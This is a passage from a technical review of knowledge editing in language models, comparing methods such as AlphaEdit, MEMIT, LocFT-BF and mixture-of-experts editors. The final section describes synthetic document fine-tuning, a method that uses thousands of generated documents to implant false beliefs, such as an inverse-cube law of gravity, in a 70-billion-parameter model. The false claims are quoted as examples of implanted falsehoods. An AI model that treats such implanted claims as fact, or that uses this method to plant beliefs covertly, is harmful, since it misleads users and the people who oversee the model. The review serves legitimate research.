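and every old key returns the same value as before, whatever Δ is and however many edits follow. The directions that P lets through form the null space of the old knowledge.

This requires directions that the old keys don't use. As *FisherEdit* (2026) describes, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvalues of KKᵀ, which measure how heavily the old keys use each direction, and treats every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold as free. In the Space Needle memory, the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. With a threshold of 2, the second direction counts as free, and the edit gives the matrix (1, −2). The Space Needle gets −1, as required, and the four subjects that share a key stay at 1. But the fifth subject, whose key uses that second direction,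 moves from 0 to −2.

The same thing happens in real models, where the old keys also come from a limited sample of text. The null space is therefore only approximate, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that AlphaEdit disturbed old knowledge in LLaMA-3-8B more as the number of edits grew, and often more than MEMIT, which is not designed to preserve old knowledge exactly.

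### When edited models collapse

Most early studies checked the edited facts and their neighbours, but a model can pass those checks even if it has otherwise stopped working. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave edited models general tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. In Llama-2-7B, most methods preserved these abilities for fewer than 20 edits, and only a few did so for hundreds. After 10,000 edits made one at a time with ROME, MEMIT or the related method PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

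The study also includes one of the few comparisons across model sizes in this area. Li and colleagues applied up to 100 edits to each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and summarized the result as larger models suffering fewer side effects. The decline did slow with size under ROME, but they reported that the effects of MEMIT and PMET appeared to be independent of size.

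Even the ROME result is hard to interpret, because the Pythia models performed poorly before editing. They scored around 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is about what guessing would give. On grade-school mathematics and a commonsense test, they scored about 5% or less. When an MMLU score fell towards zero under ROME, the model had probably stopped naming any option. The sweep therefore shows that larger Pythia models take longer to break under ROME, but provides little evidence on whether they keep knowledge or reasoning better.

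Later studies usually apply edits in batches of about 100, which postpones the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3 in 20 rounds. Editing success and general ability were stable at first but collapsed after round 10. This coincided with distortion in the edited matrices' dominant singular directions, along which a matrix acts most strongly. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tested a sequence of 20,877 CounterFact edits. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other editors, scores on general language tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits. The paper's new method kept most of those scores stable to the end.

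Models of similar size also fail at different points. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) made 15,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B but stopped at 5,000 with Qwen2.5-7B, because further edits caused severe collapse with every method. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), 1,000 edits with MEMIT reduced Mistral to chance on MMLU (24%) but left Qwen at 61%, while AlphaEdit reduced Qwen to 28%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality looked normal, so the usual editing scores did not reveal the damage. The MEMIT runs estimated C from a smaller sample than in the published setting, which may have made them less stable.

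### Repairing the fine-tuning baseline

Editing papers had long included fine-tuning as a weak baseline. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the code behind those comparisons trained on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next and never returned. They call this depth-first training. Normal fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means it goes through the whole set several times and averages the gradient over a small batch of examples at each step.

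To test the effect of training order, they split 1,000 zsRE facts into five groups and trained LLaMA-3-8B on them depth-first. Afterward, the model's accuracy on the five groups, from first trained to last, was 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%. With breadth-first training, accuracy was between 97% and 99% on all five groups.

Changing only the order, while keeping one example per step, raised the success of a standard fine-tuning editor from 75% to nearly 100% on LLaMA-3-8B, from 41% to 100% on Mistral-7B and from 59% to nearly 100% on Qwen2.5-7B. An older fine-tuning baseline, FT-L, stayed near zero because it trains only on the last token of each answer.

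Breadth-first editing alone also left the models damaged. LLaMA-3-8B's average score on five tests of general ability, including MMLU, translation and school mathematics, fell from 57.3 before editing to 39.3 after. Larger batches, which give steadier gradients, recovered much of this loss but slightly reduced generalization to rewordings.

The third repair was to choose which part of the model to train. Yang and colleagues tried five parts of every layer, which came to 160 locations in LLaMA-3-8B alone. Training almost any of them taught the model the new facts, which fits the earlier evidence that a successful edit is little indication of where a fact was stored. The harm to the rest of the model varied by location, and the second MLP matrix in a later layer was usually a safe choice. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains one chosen location breadth-first in small batches.

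The table shows results after 3,000 zsRE edits. The first figure is the percentage of edited questions that the model answered correctly when writing freely, and the second is its average general ability.

| Method | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
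| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |

AlphaEdit did well on LLaMA but not on two other models of almost the same size. LocFT-BF was weaker on CounterFact's rewordings, which put irrelevant text in front of the question. On Qwen, LocFT-BF got 11.8% of these right. Adding random prefixes during training, as MEMIT and AlphaEdit already do, raised this to 44.9%.

Yang and colleagues then increased the number of edits to 100,000 on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. LocFT-BF still made almost all edits successfully and preserved the models' general ability, although the edits generalized less well to reworded prompts. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, two recent competing methods, general ability fell sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

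They also tested 1,000 edits on Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. At least 98.6% of edits succeeded at every size, but success on reworded prompts fell from 83% at 7 billion to about 78% at 14 billion and between 65% and 70% at the two largest sizes. The paper describes performance as stable across sizes, but the new answers depended more on the original wording in the larger models.

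Part of that decline may come from tuning. Searching every layer of the 72-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, so Yang and colleagues reused the best layer from the 7-billion-parameter model, either at the same layer number or at the same relative depth. In their test of UltraEdit, success fell from 44% at 7 billion parameters to 13% at 14 billion with the same layer number, but only to 34% with the same relative depth.

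In the largest test, LocFT-BF made 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter model. It succeeded on 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the rewordings, while the model's general-ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5. This test is the strongest evidence that mass editing can work on a large model, though the largest open models are about 14 times as large.

### Model size or procedure

The collapse seems to have come mainly from the editing procedure. When Yang and colleagues changed the order of training but kept the same model and facts, success on Mistral rose from 41% to 100%. Changing the model's size has never produced such a clear difference. Differences between LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen at 7 or 8 billion parameters also show that something other than size determines when a given editor fails.

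The comparison is limited because breadth-first training needs all the facts at once, so the 100,000 edits were closer to one long fine-tuning run than to 100,000 successive updates. When a new fact arrives, LocFT-BF has to retrain on the whole collection with that fact added, or wait until a batch has built up. Yang and colleagues argue that this is practical because real updates rarely arrive one by one and their method takes less than a second per edit. That seems reasonable for routine updates, but it avoids the original problem of changing a model repeatedly without revisiting earlier edits.

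*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) addresses that problem more directly by using sequential updates designed to be equivalent to editing in one batch. After 10,000 edits, the models kept their general language abilities and the size of the edited weights stayed fairly stable. Editors that only penalize changes to earlier edits lasted longer than those without such a penalty, but could still deteriorate after thousands of edits. This result supports the same explanation because the method keeps MEMIT-style editing and changes how successive updates fit together.

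It remains unclear whether size alone helps. None of these studies ran MEMIT or AlphaEdit sequentially on a 72-billion-parameter model to see whether it could take more edits than a small one before failing. Both methods need large matrices computed from the old keys, and Yang and colleagues considered this impractical at such sizes because of the memory and time required.

### Whether edits survive later training

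Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, and any edits lost in fine-tuning have to be made again. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits survive fine-tuning in 254 configurations. They edited up to 10,000 facts with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, an editor that trains a second network to predict the weight changes. Then they fine-tuned the models on unrelated question-answering tasks. Some runs updated all the weights, while others used LoRA or DoRA, which freeze the original weights and train small added matrices.

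Edits usually decayed after fine-tuning. For instance, after 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J with AlphaEdit, LoRA fine-tuning undid 25% of the successful edits. Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models retain edits better, but their zsRE averages do not consistently improve with model size. Decay is the fall in edit success as a share of its value before fine-tuning, and the LoRA and DoRA column gives the mean of the two methods' averages.

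| Model | Parameters | LoRA and DoRA | All weights | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 43.6% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 21.6% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 22.7% | 74.4% | 39.9% |

Llama-2, the largest of the three models, lost almost as much overall as GPT-2 XL, the smallest. With LoRA and DoRA alone, both larger models lost about half as much as GPT-2 XL, which better fits the claim that larger models lose less. Under full fine-tuning, however, Llama-2 lost about twice as large a share as GPT-2 XL, while GPT-J lost very little.

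The Llama-2 figure may partly reflect damage from the fine-tuning. On CounterFact, which only tests whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one, most of Llama-2's scores after full fine-tuning were between 47% and 49%. A model that had gone back to its old facts would usually prefer the old answer and score far lower. Scores this close to 50% suggest that the model had lost its preference for either answer.

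Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J kept its edits because its MLP matrices are wider, which would make width more important than the total number of parameters. But the three models also differ in training data and design, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of width.

The choice of editor had a clearer effect. With 100 zsRE edits in Llama-2, LoRA lowered MEMIT's success by 10 percentage points and AlphaEdit's by 35. On GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning slightly improved MEMIT's scores but reduced AlphaEdit's by 65% to 81%. AlphaEdit may have lost more because it writes into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. This protects old facts, but fine-tuning could then change those directions, and damage the new facts, without increasing its own loss.

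The study also reports that fine-tuning only some layers erases more edits than fine-tuning all of them, but that result needs checking. The all-layer scores it gives for Llama-2 with AlphaEdit on CounterFact, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to those it lists elsewhere for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. It lists Llama-2's DoRA scores as 61.00% and 56.90%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers left scores of 66.00% and 57.80%, so by that comparison it erased slightly fewer edits than fine-tuning all layers.

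### Stricter tests and theoretical limits

An edit that survives can also be shallow, so that the model gives the new answer even when the prompt is negated. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", but it usually did. On a CounterFact dataset, Llama-3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98% of the normal prompts and 69% of the negated ones. On zsRE the figures were 96% and 87%.

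Editing with a negated statement had much the same effect. When Liu and colleagues edited in the claim that her mother tongue is *not* English, the model still tended to answer "English" to the plain question. They attribute this to the editors tying the subject's last token directly to the new answer and giving the words in between little influence. In a second test, the edited Qwen had to judge whether the new statement was true. After MEMIT edits, it gave the new answer to 93% of direct CounterFact questions but labeled only 37% of the same facts as true.

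Liu and colleagues say that every method collapses on all four datasets, but their results on Wiki-Counterfact, which is based on WikiData, contradict this. On that dataset, Llama-3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 78% of normal prompts and only 6% of negated ones. Models of this size may also handle "not" badly for facts they learned in pretraining, and the main results include no baseline for this. This objection applies less to the true-or-false test, which involves no negation. Both models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether edits to larger models would be as shallow.

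Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that damage follows from the geometry of hidden states. These vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. If σ is the singular value for one direction, measured over n inputs, the typical signal in that direction is σ/√n. An edit that shifts the hidden state by an amount c along it therefore causes a relative change of

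R = √n |c| / σ

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value is about 130 million times the smallest, so the same shift is about 130 million times larger relative to the signal in the weakest direction than in the strongest. If successive edits all push in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the formula shows only that weak directions are easy to disturb, not that the model relies on them. To connect disturbance with reliance, they compared R with performance during sequential editing. Reliability fell as R rose for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but there was no significant relationship for AlphaEdit. The correlations for MEMIT and ROME are weak evidence of causation, because any quantity that grows with the number of edits would correlate with a decline over the same sequence.

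Ren and colleagues' experiments make a more practical case against editing weights. After the full zsRE sequence on Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit scored 69% on the edited facts but under 9% on both locality and portability. A retrieval method, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, did better than every weight editor they tested, but answered more slowly. They also tested models with 13 and 14 billion parameters, and a distilled DeepSeek model on which editing worked even worse. However, the plain fine-tuning method in their comparison was FT-L, which still performed poorly when Yang and colleagues trained it breadth-first. They did not test LocFT-BF, so the conclusion that the damage is largely independent of the algorithm goes further than the evidence. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that their results do not rule out weight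 editing altogether.

Developers of editing methods have mostly responded to collapse by proposing new ones. *BetaEdit* acknowledges that AlphaEdit's guarantee fails in practice and tries to repair it, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* limits the damage over long sequences of edits. LocFT-BF has had the tests that were called for, in which the model writes freely and has to keep its general abilities. But Yang and colleagues scored whether the model gave the new answer, including to reworded prompts. They did not score negated prompts or true-or-false judgments, so LocFT-BF could still have the weakness that Liu and colleagues found.

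Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *One for All*, avoid changing the large model at all. Their method, OnceEdit, fine-tunes a small model, TinyLlama, on the new facts and combines its predictions with those of the large one:

combined prediction = α × small model + (1 − α) × large model

The small model learns to set α high for questions about edited facts and low for others. Because the two models may divide text into different tokens, OnceEdit first converts their predictions to a common form. The same edited TinyLlama can then update several large models. With 1,000 zsRE edits, OnceEdit gave the new answer to 99% of questions with Llama-2-7B, 95% with Mistral-7B and 84% with GPT-J. Locality was at least 98% on zsRE but only 53% to 62% on CounterFact, where the questions about neighbouring facts look more like the edits and α is harder to set correctly.

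## Editing mixture-of-experts and distilled reasoning models

The 72-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues edited is dense, meaning that it uses all of its weights for every token. But many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, and many have been further trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers have started to edit mixture-of-experts models directly, but for reasoning models they have mostly used small distilled versions.

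### Routing, and why it complicates an edit

A layer in a dense transformer has one MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer has many, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. For a token with state u, the router gives expert n the score u·eₙ, where eₙ is a vector learned for that expert. It keeps the experts with the highest scores and converts these scores into weights gₙ that add up to 1. The layer's output is then a sum over the chosen experts:

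v = Σ gₙWₙkₙ

Here kₙ is the key that expert n computes from the token, and Wₙ is that expert's second matrix. Each expert is therefore a memory like the one ROME edits, and the layer combines the values from several of these memories.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for each token, so only about 3.3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active at a time. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, uses 4 of the 32 experts in each layer. This design lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token.

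Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, describe three problems that the design creates for editors built for dense models.

- **Cost.** All the experts contribute to the same output, so a standard editor has to solve for all their matrices together. With 128 experts and keys of 1,000 dimensions, that means inverting a matrix with 128,000 rows. The work grows with the cube of the number of rows, to about two million times the work for one expert.
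- **Coupling between experts.** Suppose two experts process a token with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the edit has to change the layer's output by 1. Editing only the second expert requires changing its value by 4. Another token with the same key that gives this expert a weight of 0.75 would then shift by 3. The smallest combined change is 1.2 in the first expert and 0.4 in the second.
- **Shifts in routing.** An edit in one layer changes the state that the next router receives. If the eighth and ninth experts had almost equal scores, a slight change can swap them, and a different memory then processes the token. The swap changes the input to later routers too. This can happen even to tokens unrelated to the edited fact.

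### Solving for one expert at a time

Gu and colleagues' editor, also called MoEEdit, applies AlphaEdit's null-space projection to each expert separately, restricting changes to directions in which the expert's old keys have almost no component. The expert's output for old facts stays nearly the same, so the next router receives nearly the same input and should choose the same experts. As with AlphaEdit, the protection is only approximate.

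To avoid the huge matrix, MoEEdit uses block coordinate descent. It holds every expert but one fixed, finds the best change for that one, and moves on to the next in random order. Each step is a small least-squares problem with the solution

Δₙ = (Σ gᵢₙrᵢkᵢₙᵀ)(Σ gᵢₙ²kᵢₙkᵢₙᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The sums run over the edits i, and kᵢₙ is the key after projection into the null space. The vector rᵢ is the part of the target output that the other experts don't yet supply, and λ sets the penalty on large changes. The total error has a single minimum, so repeated passes over the experts approach the same answer as solving the full system. Six to ten passes were enough in most of Gu and colleagues' tests.

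One experiment made 1,000 edits in batches of 50 and compared MoEEdit with two forms of fine-tuning, with AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA) and with UnKE, an editor designed for longer texts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoEEdit succeeded on 99.3% of CounterFact edits and 94.1% of rewordings, with a locality score of 81.0%. UnKE came closest on the edits, at 89.3%, and succeeded on 82.9% of rewordings, but its locality score was only 48.2%.

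The result on GPT-OSS-20B was less convincing. MoEEdit succeeded on 95.9% of the edits but only 44.1% of the rewordings, and three of the four baselines did better on rewordings. Plain fine-tuning scored 58.4% on rewordings, 14 points above MoEEdit, though Gu and colleagues call its score only slightly higher. They edited five layers in Qwen and only one in GPT-OSS, which may partly explain the weaker result.

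The baselines were also weak. Fine-tuning damaged Qwen, which answered 6.4% of the edited zsRE questions correctly afterward, compared with 41.3% before any edit. Gu and colleagues did not test the breadth-first fine-tuning that had worked well on dense models, so their results do not show that mixture-of-experts models need a specialized editor.

The evidence that MoEEdit keeps routing stable is stronger. Gu and colleagues measured the overlap between the experts chosen for each token before and after editing, dividing the number chosen both times by the number chosen at least once. In Qwen's later layers, the overlap was 87% to 90% with MoEEdit, 42% to 52% with UnKE and 24% to 31% with plain fine-tuning. With eight experts per token, an overlap of 88% means that roughly one expert is swapped for every two tokens, and the swapped experts usually have low weights.

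Without the null-space projection, the overlap fell to about 73%, still well above every baseline. The projection therefore explains only part of the stability. It is also unclear how much stable routing improves the edits, because the test without the projection measured routing but not edit success. The fine-tuning baselines don't show this either, because they edited layer 30 in the main comparison but layer 7 in the routing test.

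### The closed-form editor of May 2026

Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, show that algebra removes most of the cost problem. For each edit, they stack the weighted keys from all experts into one long column. If Ψ holds these columns and R holds the required changes in output, the best update is

Δ = RΨᵀ(ΨΨᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = R(ΨᵀΨ + λI)⁻¹Ψᵀ

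Both expressions give the same answer, but the first inverts a matrix with a row for every key dimension of every expert, while the second inverts one with a row for each edit. For a batch of 50 edits, that means 50 rows instead of the 128,000 in the earlier example. The smaller matrix is enough because the null-space projection already preserves the old facts, so the equation needs no separate term for them.

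The full method, MoTE, saves more time by solving only at the last edited layer and passing scaled versions of the solution to earlier layers. It also restricts the update to patterns that the experts' weights already share. To find these patterns, it stacks the matrices of all the experts in a layer into one three-dimensional array and compresses it with a Tucker decomposition, which represents the array as a small core and one matrix per dimension.

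Maksimov and colleagues also ran MoEEdit themselves and added a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 of them per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The table shows results after 1,000 edits as three percentages, for edited questions, rewordings and locality.

| Model and test | Before editing | MoEEdit (Gu and colleagues) | MoEEdit (Maksimov and colleagues) | MoTE |
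|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, CounterFact | 13 / 15 / 84 | 99 / 94 / 81 | 98 / 87 / 83 | 97 / 83 / 80 |
| Qwen3-30B, zsRE | 41 / 41 / 41 | 84 / 78 / 43 | 75 / 67 / 43 | 73 / 64 / 43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, CounterFact | 12 / 15 / 85 | 96 / 44 / 81 | 97 / 39 / 81 | 95 / 38 / 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, zsRE | 33 / 32 / 28 | 82 / 68 / 33 | 68 / 59 / 33 | 66 / 60 / 37 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, CounterFact | 15 / 16 / 86 | – | 93 / 79 / 78 | 89 / 68 / 75 |
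| Qwen3.6-35B, zsRE | 44 / 44 / 43 | – | 61 / 55 / 41 | 58 / 52 / 39 |

MoTE was usually a little less accurate than MoEEdit but much faster. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it took 77 seconds, compared with 477 for MoEEdit, not counting the time to compute the new values. Most of the time saved came from solving at only one layer. Block coordinate descent took 105 seconds when it was also limited to one layer.

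Without the Tucker step, however, this shortcut reduced success on rewordings to about 70% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 83% for MoTE. The drop probably comes from copying an update between layers, because an expert in one layer has no particular connection to the expert with the same number in the next. If so, the Tucker step would help mainly by translating the update into each layer's own patterns. Maksimov and colleagues argue instead that an editor has to account for the structure that experts share. But in their own results, MoEEdit did better on rewordings than MoTE, even though it also ignores that structure, and it solves for each layer separately.

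The two sets of MoEEdit results differ by up to 13 points. Maksimov and colleagues used a later release of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could explain some of the gap on that model, but not the fall from 82% to 68% on GPT-OSS. The other baselines' scores for these two models are identical in both papers, so Maksimov and colleagues probably copied them, and the scores don't provide a further check.

Both editors were less successful on Qwen3.6 than on Qwen3. The larger number of experts, the shared expert, or settings that suit older models could explain the difference, but results from three models aren't enough to tell which of these contributed.

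These models are still much smaller than the largest ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about one twenty-ninth the parameters of a trillion-parameter open model, and only about half those of the largest dense model Yang and colleagues tested. Maksimov and colleagues mention DeepSeek-V4 as an example of why mixture-of-experts editing matters, but did not edit it. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on a single GPU and stored each weight in two bytes. At that precision, the weights alone of a trillion-parameter model would take up 2 terabytes.

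These studies also made only 1,000 edits in mixture-of-experts models, while Yang and colleagues made 100,000 in a dense model. The mixture-of-experts studies' main results cover only the CounterFact and zsRE benchmarks, which can miss a loss of general ability.

### The failed edits on a DeepSeek model

Most researchers lack the resources to edit a frontier reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also released much smaller distilled models trained on R1's outputs, and editing studies often use these instead.

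Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planned to include DeepSeek in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the first version of the study that tested whether edits survive fine-tuning, but dropped it because editing it worked too poorly. With MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 20.17% of zsRE questions after 1,000 edits and to 0.4% after 10,000. They conclude that current editing methods are unsuitable for emerging models such as DeepSeek.

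The main text mostly calls the model "DeepSeek", but the appendix identifies it as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a dense Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on R1's outputs. So its failure provides no evidence about mixture-of-experts models and very little about R1.

Cheng and colleagues tried three sets of layers: those that causal tracing pointed to (layers 1 to 5), those normally used for Llama-2, and those used for GPT-2 XL. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

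| Source of layer choice | zsRE, 1,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits | CounterFact, 1,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 20.17 | 0.40 | 72.20 | 69.03 |
| Llama-2 | 31.65 | 0.55 | 79.50 | 65.98 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.97 | 3.53 | 93.30 | 87.09 |

Before any edits, the model scored 24.69% on zsRE and 16.00% on CounterFact. The choice of layers mattered on CounterFact. GPT-2 XL's layer numbers worked best, although researchers had chosen them for a different model with 48 layers. The layers from causal tracing worked worst after 1,000 edits, so tracing was again a poor guide to editing. None of the three choices worked on zsRE, so a poor choice among them does not explain the failure.

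The low zsRE scores look more like a collapse of the whole model than resistance to new facts. After 1,000 edits to the traced layers, the model was less likely to give the new answers than before editing. After 10,000, its accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 21.21% to 4.14%. The CounterFact scores are higher partly because even a collapsed model can score around 50% on that test by chance. The locality score on CounterFact had fallen from 83.20% to 49.76%.

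MEMIT did little better on an ordinary Llama. In the same study, Llama-2-7B scored 45.61% on zsRE before editing and only 51.38% after 1,000 edits with MEMIT, while AlphaEdit reached 93.23%. Cheng and colleagues say AlphaEdit also performed poorly on the DeepSeek model, but they give detailed scores only for MEMIT. Yang and colleagues had also found that MEMIT did poorly on LLaMA-3-8B.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be differences between GPT and Llama models in architecture, or in their pretraining text, which could make MEMIT's estimate of the old facts inaccurate. Both explanations would apply equally to a Llama model that had not been distilled. Their layer tests also do not show whether other settings, such as the weight MEMIT gives to old facts, would have worked better.

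Poor tuning is therefore a plausible but unproven cause. Distillation may also make editing somewhat harder, since Ren and colleagues also found that editing worked worse on a distilled DeepSeek model. A clearer test would tune the same editor separately on the distilled model and on the Llama model it was built from.

### Edited facts in a chain of reasoning

Even a successful edit might not persist throughout a reasoning model's output. CounterFact and zsRE score a short answer given immediately after the prompt, but a reasoning model may mention a fact many times, combine it with others and check it before answering. In Liu and colleagues' true-or-false test, an edited model often failed to label the new statement as true, which suggests that a reasoning model could state the edited fact and then reject it when checking.

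Direct evidence is scarce. He et al. edited counterfactual facts into the same distilled DeepSeek model, individually and in sequence, and described the editing of reasoning models as largely underexplored. The closest evidence comes from ordinary models answering multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts, such as "What is the occupation of the spouse of the author of 'Three Sisters'?" If an edit changes the author, the model has to look up a different spouse and occupation, but it should still follow the same steps.

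Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, tested whether they do. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 300 multi-hop questions before and after editing, and used another model to extract the relation used at each step, such as "author of" or "spouse of". They then compared the two lists:

similarity = (sum of the similarities between matching steps) / (number of steps in the longer list)

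If the model took four steps before the edit but stopped after two afterward, the score would be 0.5 even if those two steps were unchanged. Ideally the score would be close to 1. None of the four existing methods tested scored above 0.65, and MEMIT, the only one that changes weights, scored lowest. Some of the shortfall may come from the measure itself, because the labeling model can describe the same step in different words.

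The other three methods supply new facts as text without changing the weights, but they also disrupted the reasoning. In the examples Wang and colleagues describe, the model stopped early, followed a different line of reasoning or tried to resolve the conflict between the new fact and what it had already learned. Their own method, DecKER, has the model write the steps with blanks in place of names, then fills in the blanks using the edited facts. With DecKER, accuracy fell only slightly after editing, which suggests that much of the problem comes from planning the steps and handling the new fact at the same time.

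*Reason-KE++* (2025) tackles the same problem with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to follow a fixed reasoning template. This improved scores by about 5% on average over an earlier version without that training. Most of the other methods it tested got much worse when questions needed more steps or involved several edits, or when irrelevant facts were added.

These experiments used chains of up to four steps, whereas a frontier reasoning model may write thousands of words. A longer chain gives the model more chances to revert to the old fact, but also more chances to notice and correct a mistake. These results don't show which effect would be stronger.

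### What a distilled model can stand in for

A distilled model imitates its teacher but keeps the architecture of the model it started from, and it probably recalls facts in much the same way as that model. Choe and colleagues' causal tracing supports this, since the results for DeepSeek's distilled models generally resembled those for the Qwen or Llama models they were built from. Cheng and colleagues' traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also pointed to early-layer MLPs, as traces of most ordinary Llama models do. Neither result shows in detail what distillation changes inside a model, and tracing can miss changes that matter for editing.

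A distilled model is useful for studying how edits interact with a style of reasoning. Comparing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the Llama model it was trained from would hold size and architecture fixed, so any difference in how well edits last would come from the additional training. Researchers could also follow an edited fact through a long chain of thought and see where the model stops using it.

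A dense Llama model distilled from R1 is a poor stand-in for R1 when a result depends on R1's weights. The Llama model has no router, so it can't be used to test whether an edit to R1 would send tokens to different experts. R1 also has more than 80 times as many parameters and may store the same fact in more places. An edit that succeeds in the distilled model could fail in R1, or the reverse.

Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B are better stand-ins for a frontier reasoning model because both are mixture-of-experts models that can write out long reasoning. Editing methods already work on them to some extent. Researchers could repeat the existing edits and score the answers after a full chain of reasoning, which would test routing and reasoning together.

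## Implanting beliefs by training on synthetic documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of varied documents that take a false or new claim for granted, and researchers fine-tune the target model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The editing methods described so far mostly start from a one-sentence fact and change a chosen set of weights. Researchers have tried synthetic document fine-tuning on larger models than those used to test most editing methods, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama and OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.1 series.

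### Writing the documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test, in *Believe It or Not*. One of their false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including reasons for it and some of its consequences. A model then listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific documents of each type, and wrote and revised them. They used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim. Generating these 20 million tokens cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5.

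The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents using LoRA, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. For example, after training on false trial results for a drug, it could mention the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. Adding the tag and the web pages reduced this loss of locality but did not eliminate it.

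The researchers implanted 24 facts, one at a time, and grouped them by how plausible they were.

| Group | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
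| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | A December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed |

They compared document training with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), and they kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they split each description into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit.

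A second model judged whether each response fitted the false account or the true one:

implanted belief rate = responses fitting the false account / responses fitting either account

"Belief" here means that the model behaves as if the claim were true. The formula leaves out ambiguous answers and refusals, which matters most for recent events. On open questions about recent events, the original Llama declined to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned one about a fifth of the time. The original model also often favored the false account, because the real events had been surprising. High scores on recent events are therefore weak evidence that training can overwrite a model's existing knowledge.

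### Using the fact in other tasks

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks that depend on the implanted fact, without asking about it. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven, advising on safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

Both document training and prompting usually led Llama to use the implanted fact in such tasks, but less reliably when the fact was egregious. AlphaEdit mostly failed. It could implant one aspect or consequence of a claim, but the model did not connect the pieces into a consistent account. This resembles the shallow edits that Liu and colleagues found in smaller models.

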